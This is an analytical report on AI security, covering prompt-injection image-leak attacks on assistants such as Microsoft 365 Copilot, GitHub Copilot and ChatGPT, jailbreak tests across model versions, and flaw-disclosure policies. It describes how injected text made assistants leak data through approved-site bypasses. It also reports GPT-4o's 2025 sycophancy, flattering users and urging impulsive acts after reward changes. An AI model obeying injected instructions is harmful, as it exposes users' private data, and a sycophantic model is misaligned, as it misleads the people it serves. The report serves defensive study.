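In three of these, the list included a site where anyone can collect data. Google's chatbot Bard allowed images from every address ending in google.com, and some of those addresses host small programs that anyone can write. Rehberger used one to record the leaked text, as Embrace The Red's *Hacking Google Bard* describes. Google confirmed a fix in October 2023. More than two years later, the email program Superhuman had much the same flaw. It allowed images from the Google address that hosts Google Forms, which store whatever people send them. ChatGPT's check approved a cloud storage service that lets customers see requests for their files. Rehberger reported this to OpenAI in October 2024 and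 still had no news of a fix when he published Embrace The Red's *Exfiltrating Your ChatGPT Chat History and Memories With Prompt Injection* in 2025.

ChatGPT's check had other gaps. Imperva's *From ChatBot To SpyBot* describes a way around one version of the check, which accepted an address only if it had already appeared in the conversation. Researchers at the security company Tenable got past the check by using Bing's redirects, according to eSecurity Planet's *ChatGPT Bugs Put Private Data at Risk*.

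Salesforce made a simpler mistake. Its Agentforce assistant allowed images from a web domain that Salesforce had let expire. Researchers at Noma Security registered the domain, and the assistant sent them customers' details. Salesforce corrected its list of allowed domains and added a second control on the links its agents produce.

In the remaining four cases, a service on the list passed the request on to another site. The browser checks only the first, approved address, so the list doesn't restrict where the service sends the request. All four cases affected Microsoft or GitHub.

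The first was EchoLeak, which Aim Labs reported in January 2025. It affected Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant with access to a user's work emails and files. The attack used an uncommon image syntax that Microsoft's filter had missed, and a Teams address that forwarded requests. Petri's *GitHub Copilot Chat Hit by ‘CamoLeak’ Flaw Allowing Silent Data Exfiltration* reports that in June, Omer Mayraz of Legit Security, who had also found the GitLab flaw, discovered CamoLeak in GitHub Copilot Chat. CamoLeak sent data through the service that GitHub runs to display outside images safely. According to MintMCP, GitHub responded in August by switching off all images in Copilot Chat.

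The third case is CVE-2026-42824, which its finders call SearchLeak. It again affected Microsoft 365 Copilot, and the victim had to click a link to a genuine Microsoft address. Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026) traces the leak to three weaknesses, all of which the attack needed. Copilot treated text in the link as instructions. The browser loaded an image in the answer while the answer was still arriving, before Microsoft's code made it harmless. Bing, which was on the approved list, fetched the attacker's address from its own servers. The Next Web reported that Microsoft assigned the CVE ID on 4 June 2026 and rated the flaw critical.

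Two of these weaknesses had public precedents. In May 2025, Mayraz had described a similar timing problem in GitLab's Duo, which could display part of an answer before a filter had processed it. EchoLeak had already shown that an approved Microsoft service could pass data on.

Simonovich's *ReLeak* (2026), published on 3 December, described three more attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot, found at the security company Cato Networks, that required no click. One used an image and also sent data out through Bing, according to Nexo Causal's *ReLeak* (2026). Microsoft patched the three flaws on 17 September, 11 November and 15 November, and Cato knew of no real-world use of them, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026). It is unclear whether SearchLeak and ReLeak used the same Bing function. If they did, the June patch closed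 one route to it and left another open.

The list still helps, since each attacker in these cases first had to find a second weakness. trackr.live's *The Model Writes the URL That Leaks Your Data* recommends approving only files or folders that a company controls, and never a service that will fetch any address it receives. Switching images off is safer still, but it removes charts and pictures that users may want, and it only stops leaks through images. In Embrace The Red's *Copirate 365 at DEF CON*, Rehberger got data out of Microsoft 365 Copilot by making it load a font, for which Microsoft had set looser rules.

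### Counting the cases

The table covers image leaks with a known date and some record of how the company responded or what the finder did. Each date is that of the private report or, if that isn't public, of publication. "Other company" means the same flaw appeared in a product from a company that hadn't fixed it before. "Same company" means the company had already fixed the flaw elsewhere, at least partly. Any attack that got past an approved-sites list is under "passed a list", whichever company it affected.

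| Product | Reported | Company's response | Fix | Group | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, web version (OpenAI) | 9 April 2023 | Called it a feature | Partial address check, December 2023 | Starting point | Embrace The Red |
| Bing Chat (Microsoft) | 8 April 2023 | Accepted | Approved-sites list, 15 June 2023 | Other company | Embrace The Red |
| Claude (Anthropic) | 12 July 2023 | Accepted | Click to show image, 26 July 2023 | Other company | Embrace The Red |
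| Azure AI Playground (Microsoft) | 24 July 2023 | Accepted | Image mark disabled, 13 September 2023 | Same company | Embrace The Red |
| Generative AI Studio (Google) | 30 August 2023 | Accepted in 22 minutes | No images or links, by 19 October 2023 | Other company | Embrace The Red |
| Bard (Google) | 19 September 2023 | Accepted | Probably a filter, by 19 October 2023 | Passed a list | Embrace The Red |
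| Colab AI (Google) | 29 November 2023 | Accepted, without a reward | Image leak closed, by January 2024 | Same company | Embrace The Red |
| NotebookLM (Google) | 4 December 2023 | Confirmed, then delayed | Image leak closed, by 19 April 2024 | Same company | Embrace The Red |
| GitHub Copilot Chat (Microsoft) | 25 February 2024 | Already tracking it | Trusted sites only, by 12 June 2024 | Same company | Embrace The Red |
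| ChatGPT, macOS app (OpenAI) | June 2024 | Accepted | New app version, September 2024 | Same company | Embrace The Red |
| Google AI Studio (Google) | August 2024 | Gave no date at first | Images shown as text, August 2024 | Same company | Embrace The Red |
| ChatGPT address check (OpenAI) | October 2024 | No update by publication | None confirmed | Passed a list | Embrace The Red |
| Claude, iPhone app (Anthropic) | Published December 2024 | Accepted | App repaired, by December 2024 | Same company | Willison |
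| Microsoft 365 Copilot, EchoLeak | January 2025 | Accepted | Patch, by June 2025 | Passed a list | Willison |
| GitLab Duo (GitLab) | Published May 2025 | Accepted | Trusted addresses only | Other company | Willison |
| Amp (Sourcegraph) | 14 June 2025 | Accepted | Quick repair | Other company | Embrace The Red |
| GitHub Copilot Chat, CamoLeak (Microsoft) | June 2025 | Accepted | Images off, 14 August 2025 | Passed a list | MintMCP |
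| Agentforce (Salesforce) | Published September 2025 | Accepted | List corrected, links restricted | Passed a list | Willison |
| Copilot Chat (Microsoft) | 15 October 2025 | Not a vulnerability | None | Same company | Checkmarx's *Exploiting Markdown Injection in AI agents* |
| Antigravity (Google) | November 2025 | "Intended behavior", then a known issue | Promised | Same company | Embrace The Red |
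| Superhuman | Published January 2026 | Treated as high priority | Repair issued | Passed a list | Willison |
| Copilot Cowork (Microsoft) | Published May 2026 | None on record | None on record | Same company | PromptArmor |
| Microsoft 365 Copilot, CVE-2026-42824 | Published June 2026 | Rated critical | Patch, by 15 June 2026 | Passed a list | Varonis |
| Microsoft 365 Copilot, ReLeak | Published December 2026 | Accepted | Patches, September to November 2026 | Passed a list | AIAIAI.FYI |

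Apart from the starting point, the table has 23 entries. Five are the same flaw in another company's product, ten are the same flaw in another product of a company that had already fixed it, and eight are variants that got past an approved-sites list. A few entries could be classified differently. If GitHub is treated as a separate company from Microsoft, its 2024 entry moves from the second group to the first, making the counts six and nine. The Google AI Studio entry may be a regression.

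Five of the eight variants also affected companies that had already fixed the leak, bringing the total to 15 of the 23 entries. In this record, companies failed to carry a fix over to their own products, or to make it hold, about twice as often as the flaw appeared at a company new to it. Poor communication between competitors can't explain those 15 cases.

That ratio partly reflects where researchers looked. Microsoft and Google, which have many AI products, account for 15 of the 24 entries, and a researcher who has found a flaw in one Google product will naturally try another. Rehberger found or helped find 15 of the 24. The table leaves out products that restricted images from the start, so it can't show what share of AI products had the flaw. It also leaves out some products that had it, such as Writer.com and Amazon Q, which Willison lists without dates.

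The 24 entries are not 24 separate discoveries, because it isn't rediscovery when one person takes the same idea to ten companies. The clearest case of rediscovery is the first, when Samoilenko and Rehberger found the ChatGPT leak days apart. GitHub was already tracking its flaw when Rehberger wrote. Another researcher, p1njc70r, also reported the Antigravity leak, though the method was well known by then.

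### The reasons for not fixing it

In 2023, OpenAI answered that the behaviour was a feature. This was partly right, because people do want to see images in a chat, but they rarely need a chatbot to load one from any website without asking. Microsoft kept images in Bing Chat but limited where they could come from. OpenAI restricted the feature eight months after its answer.

Google gave a similar answer about Antigravity in November 2025, when it told p1njc70r that the image leak was "intended behavior". Willison (2025) noted that Google's public page for the product listed data leaks among the known issues its team was working to fix, so the label may have meant only that Google already knew about the leak and would not pay for the report. Google had also closed this leak in five of its own products, and it advertises that its Gemini assistant doesn't display outside images.

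Microsoft gave more detailed reasons when it rejected Checkmarx's report on Copilot Chat that same month. It said the attack required several unusual actions by the user and did not work reliably, and that the product showed warnings. Microsoft also assumes that people review and trust the code they choose to run. The first reason is partly fair, since Checkmarx concedes that getting the assistant to read the attacker's material can be complicated. But Microsoft had fixed the Azure AI Playground in 2023, even though users had to paste in the attacker's text themselves. An attack that works only some of the time can still leak a password. Trusting one's own code also offers little protection when the assistant reads the instructions in an online article.

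Google's refusal to act on another Checkmarx report, about links in Gemini's answers, is easier to defend. Links can leak data in the same way as images, but only if the user clicks them. Google closed the report after four days as "Won't Fix (Infeasible)" and added that the problem was not severe enough to track as a security bug. A general assistant has to be able to link to sites that nobody has approved in advance, so a complete fix is probably infeasible. But a partial fix is feasible, since Google's own Colab shows a confirmation page before it opens a link to an outside site, although Rehberger found that links to Google's addresses skip it.

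## Do fixed failures return in later model versions?

The image leak was a flaw in the code around the model, so its fix can stay in place when a company changes the model. A fix made by training applies to only one set of weights, so the company has to make it again for the next set. Public tests of successive versions have found both gains and losses in safety, sometimes in the same model. These tests seldom show whether a particular repaired flaw came back, because the testers choose their own attacks and don't have the company's list of repairs.

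### How a new version loses a fix

Suppose Alder's April model comes from a new pretraining run. It starts with none of the March model's refusals, so Alder has to train it to refuse the play trick too. The same examples may not give the same result, since in Chang and colleagues' study, separately pretrained models had different weak points after identical safety training.

Alder could instead keep the March base model and repeat only the later training. Whether the fix survives then depends on whether the new safety data still cover the trick. Training for an unrelated purpose can also weaken the fix. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (2026), a study of the security of AI-written code, cites evidence that fine-tuning on harmless data can erode a model's safety training, more so for some categories of harm than for others.

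Alder can put its existing filter in front of the April model, but somebody has to do that for every product and every way of reaching the model. According to Abraham and Bucknall's *Silent Updates* (2026), a company can change filters, standing instructions and the rules that decide which model handles a request without changing the model's public name. A user may therefore lose a protection even though the model hasn't changed, or keep it when the model is replaced. Protection can also depend on who sells access to the model. Microsoft's Azure service filters content by default when customers use OpenAI's models, but OpenAI's own service for programmers doesn't apply that filter.

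Companies that build products on an AI model can be switched to a new version without asking for it. The Chinese company DeepSeek offered a succession of different models under the name "deepseek-chat", with ten documented releases in 19 months. A bank that used "deepseek-chat" for its help desk and tested it in the first month would have had to repeat the tests after each change to know whether its fixes still worked.

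### The same attacks on old and new models

In June and July 2026, the research organisation FAR.AI tested seven models from four companies for universal jailbreaks (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026, *AI Security Leaderboard*). The researchers built each attack from a set of 67 known techniques, such as fictional framing, false authority and encoded text. They drew 1,000 of the more than 100 million possible combinations at random, and an experienced tester put together another 500.

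They had 72 harmful requests in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyberattacks. To save money, they first tried each combination on eight requests per domain. If it succeeded on at least half, they tried it on 24 others, and if it again succeeded on half, they ran all 72. A combination counted as a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least 54 of the 72 requests in a domain (75%).

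| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 chosen by the expert |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 |
| Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 | 0 | 0 |

Neither Anthropic's nor OpenAI's newer model did worse on this test than its older one. The test can't detect smaller changes, though, because a score of zero can't improve and can hide a slight decline. If 1,000 random attempts produce no successful jailbreaks, the true success rate could still be as high as about 0.3% at 95% confidence, or about 300,000 working combinations out of 100 million. Timm and colleagues also left out attacks that adapt to a model's answers, which tend to work better against the most resistant models. People who checked a sample of the results found that the automated evaluator had missed about 24% of the successful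 jailbreaks.

From Grok 4.3 to Grok 4.5, the number of universal jailbreaks among the expert's combinations fell from ten to none in biology but stayed about level or rose in the other four domains. The random search found more universal jailbreaks overall on the newer model. A safeguard aimed at biology would explain this pattern, but an outside test can't show whether Grok's developer added one. The ten attacks may also still work on many requests, since an attack whose successes fell from 54 of the 72 requests to 53 would no longer count as universal.

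The researchers rewrote most of the public attacks they collected because they expected companies to have blocked the widely circulated wording but not the techniques behind it.

Timm and colleagues think the strongest safeguards come from more than a year of work on layered defences. Anthropic deployed such a system with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, and OpenAI with ChatGPT Agent that July. Both companies have released several models since, so at least some of that protection has probably carried over to later models. Davies's *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk from the UK AI Security Institute, also describes progress between versions. The time needed to jailbreak some models rose from ten minutes to seven hours within six months, although the institute's testers still broke every system they tried.

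Other harms may not receive the same protection. In *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs*, Ford, Van Doren and Dix (2026) gave two generations of models from four companies the same 726 prompts, which sought help with illegal activity, disinformation and unethical behaviour. Human raters judged the answers. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave harmful answers to a larger share of the prompts than GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.5 had, while the newer Pixtral and Qwen models improved on their predecessors. The newer GPT and Claude models also refused outright less often. Their developers may have deliberately accepted some extra risk to make them more helpful. Different groups of raters judged the two generations, which could also have affected the results.

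### Old attacks fail while new ones succeed

A model can get worse without its old flaws returning. In *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations*, Mitra (2026) studied four generations of Gemma, Google's family of models with public weights. Mitra ran an automated search for attacks three times on each model. The search started from a set of harmful requests and repeatedly altered its attacks, keeping the ones that worked best. Mitra then tried the resulting attacks on the other generations. The table gives the share of attacks that produced a harmful answer from the model they were made for.

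| Model | All attacks | Cybercrime | Misinformation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 1 | 21.3% | 70.4% | 7.4% |
| Gemma 2 | 19.0% | 47.2% | 16.7% |
| Gemma 3 | 33.7% | 83.3% | 79.6% |
| Gemma 4 | 12.3% | 1.9% | 52.8% |

In every run, Gemma 3 did worse than Gemma 2, and Gemma 4 did better than Gemma 3. Three runs are too few for statistical significance, and the models also differ in size, from 7 billion to 31 billion weights. The labels are uncertain too. A larger model reviewed 46 answers that the original judge had labeled harmful and gave 34 of them the same label.

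Attacks made for one generation rarely worked on another. Between 4.5% and 6.7% of those made for other generations succeeded on Gemma 3. These percentages understate transfer, because most of the attacks had failed even on their original targets. Attacks made for Gemma 1 or Gemma 2 worked on Gemma 3 roughly a fifth to a third as often as on their original targets. Most of Gemma 3's weakness therefore came from attacks that the search found on Gemma 3 itself. A company that retested only its old attacks would have missed much of the decline.

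Mitra suggests that adding the ability to read images may have disrupted Gemma 3's safety training. Gemma 4 can read images too, so any such damage was avoidable. The decline could also be due to changes in the training data or method, or to the model being more capable, which would give the search more to exploit.

Comparing only the second and fourth generations would have shown steady progress. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* shows the same problem with AI-written code, where insecure output can harm users even without an attacker. In the Qwen, Z.ai and Moonshot families, the gap between working code and secure code was smaller in the newest version than in the first, but it had widened in between. The widening appeared when the researchers took 50 samples per task, but not when they took one.

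A small drop in a safety score is weak evidence that a fix was lost, because these scores vary a good deal between versions anyway. *The Moving Target* (2026) followed four lines of open-source chat models through eight version changes. Safety-related scores tended to rise, but the changes had a standard deviation of about 7.5 percentage points.

### Why two benchmark releases can't be compared

MLCommons, an industry consortium that runs shared AI tests, published its jailbreak benchmark v1.0 in October 2026. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026, *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*) gave eight models with public weights 264 harmful requests, first in plain form and then disguised by known attacks. The share of unsafe answers rose from 11.08% for the plain requests to 18.65% for the disguised ones, an increase of 7.57 percentage points. In the previous release, v0.5, the increase was 19.8 points.

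Maple and colleagues warn against reading this as an improvement in the models, because they changed the models, the requests, the attacks and the automated evaluator. The choice of models alone could account for much of the difference. The three smaller models averaged an increase of about 21 points, close to the old figure, so the five larger ones must have averaged about zero to give an overall average of 7.57. With five models like the smaller ones and three like the larger ones, the overall average would have been about 13 points, even though no model had changed.

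Three of the larger models gave fewer unsafe answers under attack than without it. They may have recognised the attacks and refused, or failed to understand the disguised requests. The evaluator may also have missed some unsafe answers because they were disguised. One of the three, the 31-billion-parameter version of Gemma 4, did best in Mitra's study, so it is somewhat more plausible that this model really resisted the attacks.

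The evaluator's errors add to the uncertainty. On a sample that people had labelled, it missed 16.4% of the unsafe answers and flagged 37.9% of the safe ones. The second rate can't apply to the whole benchmark, because the evaluator would then have flagged at least 37.9% of all answers, and it flagged less than 19%. The labelled sample must have been harder to judge than the average answer, so its error rates can't be used to correct the headline figures.

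Running v1.0 of the MLCommons test on an old model and its successor would give a fair comparison. MLCommons keeps the attack prompts secret, which makes it harder for a company to train a model on them to pass the test without making the model safer in general. But MLCommons plans to change the evaluator and the choice of models again for v1.1, so scores from that release won't show how newer models compare with older ones unless somebody also reruns the older models.

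### Too much agreement with users

OpenAI's best-known safety regression came from an update, not an attack. In April 2025, an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, made it noticeably more sycophantic, meaning too eager to agree with users and please them. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

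OpenAI completed the release on Friday 25 April and recognised the problem by Sunday. That night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

OpenAI trains its models partly by having them write answers, scoring those answers with several reward signals, and making high-scoring answers more likely. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, among other changes. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

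In an invented example of how this can happen, honest criticism scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.4 in users' ratings, while flattery scores 0.4 on the main signal and 0.9 in users' ratings.

| Weight of main signal and user ratings | Score for criticism | Score for flattery | What the model learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% and 20% | 0.72 | 0.50 | To criticise |
| 50% and 50% | 0.60 | 0.65 | To flatter |

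The signal that favours honesty is still part of the training, but it no longer determines the outcome. A company that checked only whether its old safeguard was still in place would miss the problem.

OpenAI's launch checks did not include a specific test for sycophancy. Some of its expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the other evaluations looked good and users in a small trial liked the model, so OpenAI released it.

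In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI promised to adjust its training methods and standing instructions. In a longer account, it said it was adding sycophancy tests to its launch checks. It also committed to blocking a release over behaviour problems even when user trials looked good, and to explaining the known limitations of smaller updates. Returning to the old version ended the immediate problem, but only these changes could protect later models.

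Any rival could read this explanation and add a similar test. If many had done so successfully, sycophancy should have declined across the industry. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, looked for such a trend in 102 models from 17 companies. For each of 30 decisions, such as how to invest money, they sent every model two opening messages, from users leaning in opposite directions. Another AI model counted the arguments for and against the user's leaning in each reply. Every model tested gave more arguments for it than against it. From 2024 onwards, the share of arguments supporting the user's leaning fell by 0.24 percentage points a year, which is indistinguishable from no change.

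That is evidence against a broad improvement after OpenAI's account, though a straight trend line could hide a short rise and fall in 2025. The test also measures one-sided advice, which is milder than the behaviour that led OpenAI to withdraw its update. Mild sycophancy may do less harm than people fear. In an experiment with 1,500 participants, Conlon and Schwardmann found that chatting with a sycophantic model brought the decisions of people with opposite leanings closer together. The effect shrank when the researchers instructed the model to be more sycophantic.

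Whether a newer version is more sycophantic can depend on how the user disagrees. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, asked models to judge 240 moral situations and then replayed each conversation with one added remark from the user. The user either stated the opposite opinion or questioned the answer without giving an opinion. The table shows how much more often two Anthropic models changed their answer after the remark than in an identical conversation without it.

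| Model | User states the opposite opinion | User only questions the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +2.9 points | +15.2 points |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | +25.5 points | +4.0 points |

A tester using only the first kind of remark would report a serious regression, while one using only the second would report a clear improvement. Across ten models from three companies, a model's rank on one kind of remark barely predicted its rank on the other. These moral questions have no agreed answers, so changing an answer isn't always a mistake. But a launch check that covers one form of sycophancy could easily pass a model in which another form has increased.

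### Following one failure over time

The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms from AI systems, defines a "variant" as a further case that involves the same AI system and causes as a listed incident and produces similar harm. This definition is narrower than the one used in software security. Similar harm from a rival's chatbot is listed as a separate incident, so counting variants can't show how often failures recur across companies.

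The incidents themselves show that similar harms do recur. The database has separate entries for a Belgian man whose suicide after conversations with a chatbot on the Chai app was reported in 2023, and for a Florida teenager who died in 2024 after using Character.AI. In both cases, a relative said the chatbot had played a part. Such entries draw largely on news reports and court documents, which can establish that two companies faced similar allegations but rarely show whether the chatbots had the same flaw or whether a fix at the first company would have helped at the second.

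Tracking a fix means naming the failure and running the same test on each later release. In the GPT-5 system card, the safety report published with the model in August 2025, OpenAI compared GPT-5 with GPT-4o on its own sycophancy test and reported a large improvement, but this covers only one model change at one company. Timm, Mitra, Ford, Maple and their colleagues tested many more models, but none of these researchers took a flaw that a company had announced as fixed and traced it through later releases.

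Companies publish only some of what outsiders would need to tell whether fixed failures return. In Abraham and Bucknall's audit of nine developers, six published safety comparisons between versions, but only two marked safety-relevant changes in their release notes. Only Anthropic named the exact version it had evaluated, and some of its results still came from other internal versions. None of the nine gave outsiders a way to confirm that they were using the system described in the safety report. One person scored the developers, and a co-author then checked the evidence.

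Outsiders can run their own tests, but only while the old model is available. Anthropic withdrew Claude 3 Haiku from its own service in April 2026, and Amazon's cloud service listed it until September. Once every host has removed a closed model, nobody outside the company can check whether a flaw in its successor is new.

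## Why do reports of AI flaws stop at one company?

Outsiders who test AI models sometimes find a jailbreak that the company doesn't know about. The company can usually fix it once told, and a jailbreak that works on a resistant model often works on rivals' models too, so one report could lead to fixes at several companies. But researchers often have no safe way to report a jailbreak even to one company, according to *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026).

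Rich Barton-Cooper and Adam Gleave both write from experience and have a stake in the subject. Barton-Cooper has found universal jailbreaks in several families of models. Gleave runs FAR.AI, which published the AI Security Leaderboard and tests models for developers including OpenAI. FAR.AI could therefore gain from the wider outside testing that he and Barton-Cooper call for.

### Finding somewhere to send it

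Suppose a researcher finds a universal jailbreak that gets models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) to explain how to make a biological weapon. Posting the jailbreak online would let anyone use it, so the researcher looks for a private way to tell each company.

*Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Woods and Li, 2025) examined the reporting policies of 264 companies that sell AI products. It found no public channel for reporting flaws at 96 of them (36%). Among companies that provide models, the share was only 8%, so a researcher can usually find some way to contact them. But only 48 of the 264 companies mentioned AI flaws in their policies, 11 mentioned jailbreaks, and three accepted reports of them.

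Companies were more open to reports of prompt injection, which ten accepted and four excluded. Bug bounties, which pay outsiders to report flaws, mostly deal with attacks on a company or its users. Prompt injection fits because the attacker harms another user, whereas in a jailbreak the attacker is the user and any victims are outside the product. Google gave this as a reason for excluding jailbreaks, writing that a jailbreak only "impacts a user's own session".

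In August 2024, no technology company had a formal process for paying outsiders who found safety flaws in a chatbot's answers, according to Axios' *Anthropic wants to pay hackers to find model flaws* (2024). Anthropic began testing an invitation-only program that month. Two years later, Barton-Cooper and Gleave could name only two leading developers, Anthropic and OpenAI, with any concrete way to report jailbreaks.

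Even at those two, the researcher has to find the right program. In March 2026, OpenAI opened a public bounty for safety problems, which covers prompt injections that work at least half the time but excludes jailbreaks (OpenAI, 2026). For a jailbreak, the researcher would have to apply to a private bounty for universal jailbreaks in biology, so one that worked only for chemical weapons wouldn't qualify. OpenAI made the private bounty ongoing in July and doubled its reward to $50,000 (OpenAI, 2026).

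Anthropic also excludes jailbreaks from its public security bounty, but the bounty's terms give an email address where anyone can report them. Barton-Cooper and Gleave therefore slightly overstate the problem when they write that a researcher outside the private bounties has nowhere to report a weapons jailbreak safely. However, the terms do not commit Anthropic to any particular response.

Google's AI bounty excludes jailbreaks, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*. Google's *How we’re securing the AI frontier* tells people to report unsafe content through the product's feedback button. Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that Meta also excludes jailbreaks. SpaceXAI's security terms, which xAI published with an expiry date of June 2026, direct jailbreak reports to a safety team's email address.

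In October 2025, Barton-Cooper reported a universal jailbreak to xAI's safety email address. The email included screenshots of several harmful answers, among them redacted evidence of step-by-step guidance on a highly destructive chemical weapon. xAI sent only an automatic reply. The company promises on its *Trust & Safety* page to take every report seriously, and it may have acted on this one without answering. But without a further reply, a researcher can't tell whether anyone has read the email or fixed the flaw.

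Two researchers, Fire and Rokach, had a similar experience when they told several leading developers about a universal jailbreak that affected their models. Futurism reports that some developers didn't answer and others replied that the jailbreak was outside their bounty's scope. These are the researchers' own accounts, and nobody has published a count of how many jailbreak reports companies answer.

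### Permission to tell the next company

Researchers accepted into OpenAI's private bounty sign a non-disclosure agreement. Under the terms in OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program*, the agreement covers all "prompts, completions, findings, and communications." Anthropic's private bounty forbids participants from disclosing jailbreaks outside the program without Anthropic's express consent, even after the company has fixed them, according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave. They consider it legally unclear whether participants in either program may report a flaw to another company.

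Anthropic has looser rules for other kinds of flaw.

| Program | What it accepts | Who can report | Telling another affected company | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, biology | Universal jailbreaks | Accepted applicants | Unclear, since all findings are confidential | OpenAI |
| Anthropic, weapons | Universal jailbreaks | Accepted applicants | Unclear, since disclosure needs consent | Barton-Cooper and Gleave |
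| Anthropic, cyberattacks | Jailbreaks of Claude Fable 5 | Anyone | Allowed | Barton-Cooper and Gleave |
| Anthropic, security | Flaws in code and infrastructure | Anyone | Allowed for similar flaws | Anthropic |

Private bounties make it hard to report a text that defeats every model to more than one company. Once the researcher submits it to OpenAI, it is confidential, so they can't show it to Anthropic without OpenAI's permission. The same problem arises if they go to Anthropic first. Either company could give permission when asked, but how often they do so isn't public. The researcher could avoid the conflict by writing to all five companies before signing anything, but Google and Meta offer no suitable route.

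Even the looser rules work badly for jailbreaks. Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* bars researchers from telling third parties about a flaw in its systems until Anthropic gives written notice, while its security bounty lets them report similar flaws elsewhere. Researchers can usually obey both rules with ordinary code, because a report about another company's website need not mention Anthropic's. But a jailbreak report to Google contains the text that also works on Claude, so sending it could break the first rule. The cyberattack program avoids this problem by explicitly allowing researchers to report the same jailbreak to other companies. Under an older policy that it closed in May, Anthropic (2026) went further for ordinary security flaws and asked researchers to send a separate report to every affected AI organisation.

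Researchers who won't sign an NDA can stay silent or publish. Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that many choose to publish on the social network X, where attackers can read the jailbreak before any company has fixed it. When OpenAI announced its biology bounty for GPT-5.5, many commenters on the forum Hacker News objected to the NDA. One, who said the subject was a personal interest, called signing "a lot to ask". These comments are too few to show how many skilled testers decline to take part because of the NDA.

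### Who decides how serious it is

The company that trained a model usually decides how serious a reported flaw is. Barton-Cooper and Gleave complain that the criteria are often unpublished and differ between companies. Even FAR.AI, which has contacts at many developers, finds that they listen but dispute the severity of its findings and decide for themselves when to fix the flaws.

Published criteria for a universal jailbreak already differ. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 biology bounty paid its full reward only for a single prompt that got the model to answer all five test questions. A prompt that worked on four, an 80% success rate, might earn a smaller award. On FAR.AI's leaderboard, a 75% success rate in one domain is enough to count as universal. The tests use different questions, but the example shows how two careful testers could label the same jailbreak differently.

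A dispute in June 2026 showed how much can depend on a flaw's grade. Within days of the launch of Claude Fable 5, the US government got access to the model suspended, reportedly over a jailbreak that unlocked some help with hacking. Anthropic tested the reported technique and found that less capable models, including GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, could find the same software flaws. It concluded that the jailbreak exposed none of Fable 5's unusual abilities. That may be right, but Anthropic was judging its own product and had a strong reason to want it back on sale.

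Anthropic then published a draft scale for grading cyber jailbreaks, on which it had worked with partners. It runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Four scores determine the starting level:

- how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools
- how many kinds of hacking task it works on
- how little effort it takes to turn it into a working attack
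- how easily an attacker could find or obtain it

If the first score is zero, the jailbreak is rated CJS-0 regardless of the other scores. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a software flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to discover the flaw then would have been serious, but the same jailbreak would score zero today because every security scanner detects Log4Shell. Company staff may raise the final level but not lower it below the calculated one, which limits how far they can play down a finding.

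None of the four scores measures how many companies' models the jailbreak works on. The first score could even discourage sharing. If five models can find the same software flaw, each company can point to the other four and argue that its model adds little. That is a reasonable way to judge how much one model helps an attacker, but it doesn't identify which companies need a fix. A grade used to decide which companies to tell about a jailbreak would need a separate score for whether it works on other companies' models.

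### The companies' reasons

Google's main objection to a disclosure program for jailbreaks is that fixing them "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some defences can use a few examples to block a whole class of jailbreaks. A company can often stop a particular attack quickly, but the UK AI Security Institute's testers still broke every system they tried, so lasting protection does take long-term work. That is a good reason not to promise a repair within 90 days, but it doesn't justify refusing a description of a new attack, because people working on long-term defences need examples too.

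Google also prefers its feedback button because it records details such as the model version, which engineers need to diagnose the problem. That is a sound reason, but when Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried the button, they could only give an answer a label such as "Offensive/Unsafe", not explain the method that produced it. They also received no acknowledgement. A universal jailbreak can produce any number of harmful answers, so reporting them one at a time gives engineers little idea of what links them. Google could keep the automatic record and add a form for describing the method.

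The best argument for confidentiality is that a working jailbreak could cause irreversible harm if it circulated. Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept this and would keep full prompts and harmful answers secret, but they would let researchers describe their work in general terms after a fix or an agreed period. They also want researchers to have explicit permission to notify governments and any other company whose models are affected.

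That compromise seems right for companies that have the same flaw, because if they aren't told, their users can keep using the jailbreak. Each extra recipient adds some risk of a leak, so a company might reasonably insist on a secure channel. Publication is harder to settle. Anthropic aims to publish details of serious flaws it finds in other people's software after 30 days, and of other flaws after 45, unless it has a compelling security reason to wait. A jailbreak may have no complete fix by then, and even a general description might help someone rebuild it. An embargo on jailbreaks may need to last longer than one on software flaws, but that doesn't justify an NDA with no end date.

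A more ordinary problem is that sorting out weak reports takes staff time. Suppose a company receives 1,000 reports a month, 20 of them serious, and each takes half an hour to check. Checking them all takes 500 hours a month, or 25 hours for each serious report. Five companies in Piao and colleagues' study also excluded certain AI flaws because testers can't always reproduce them.

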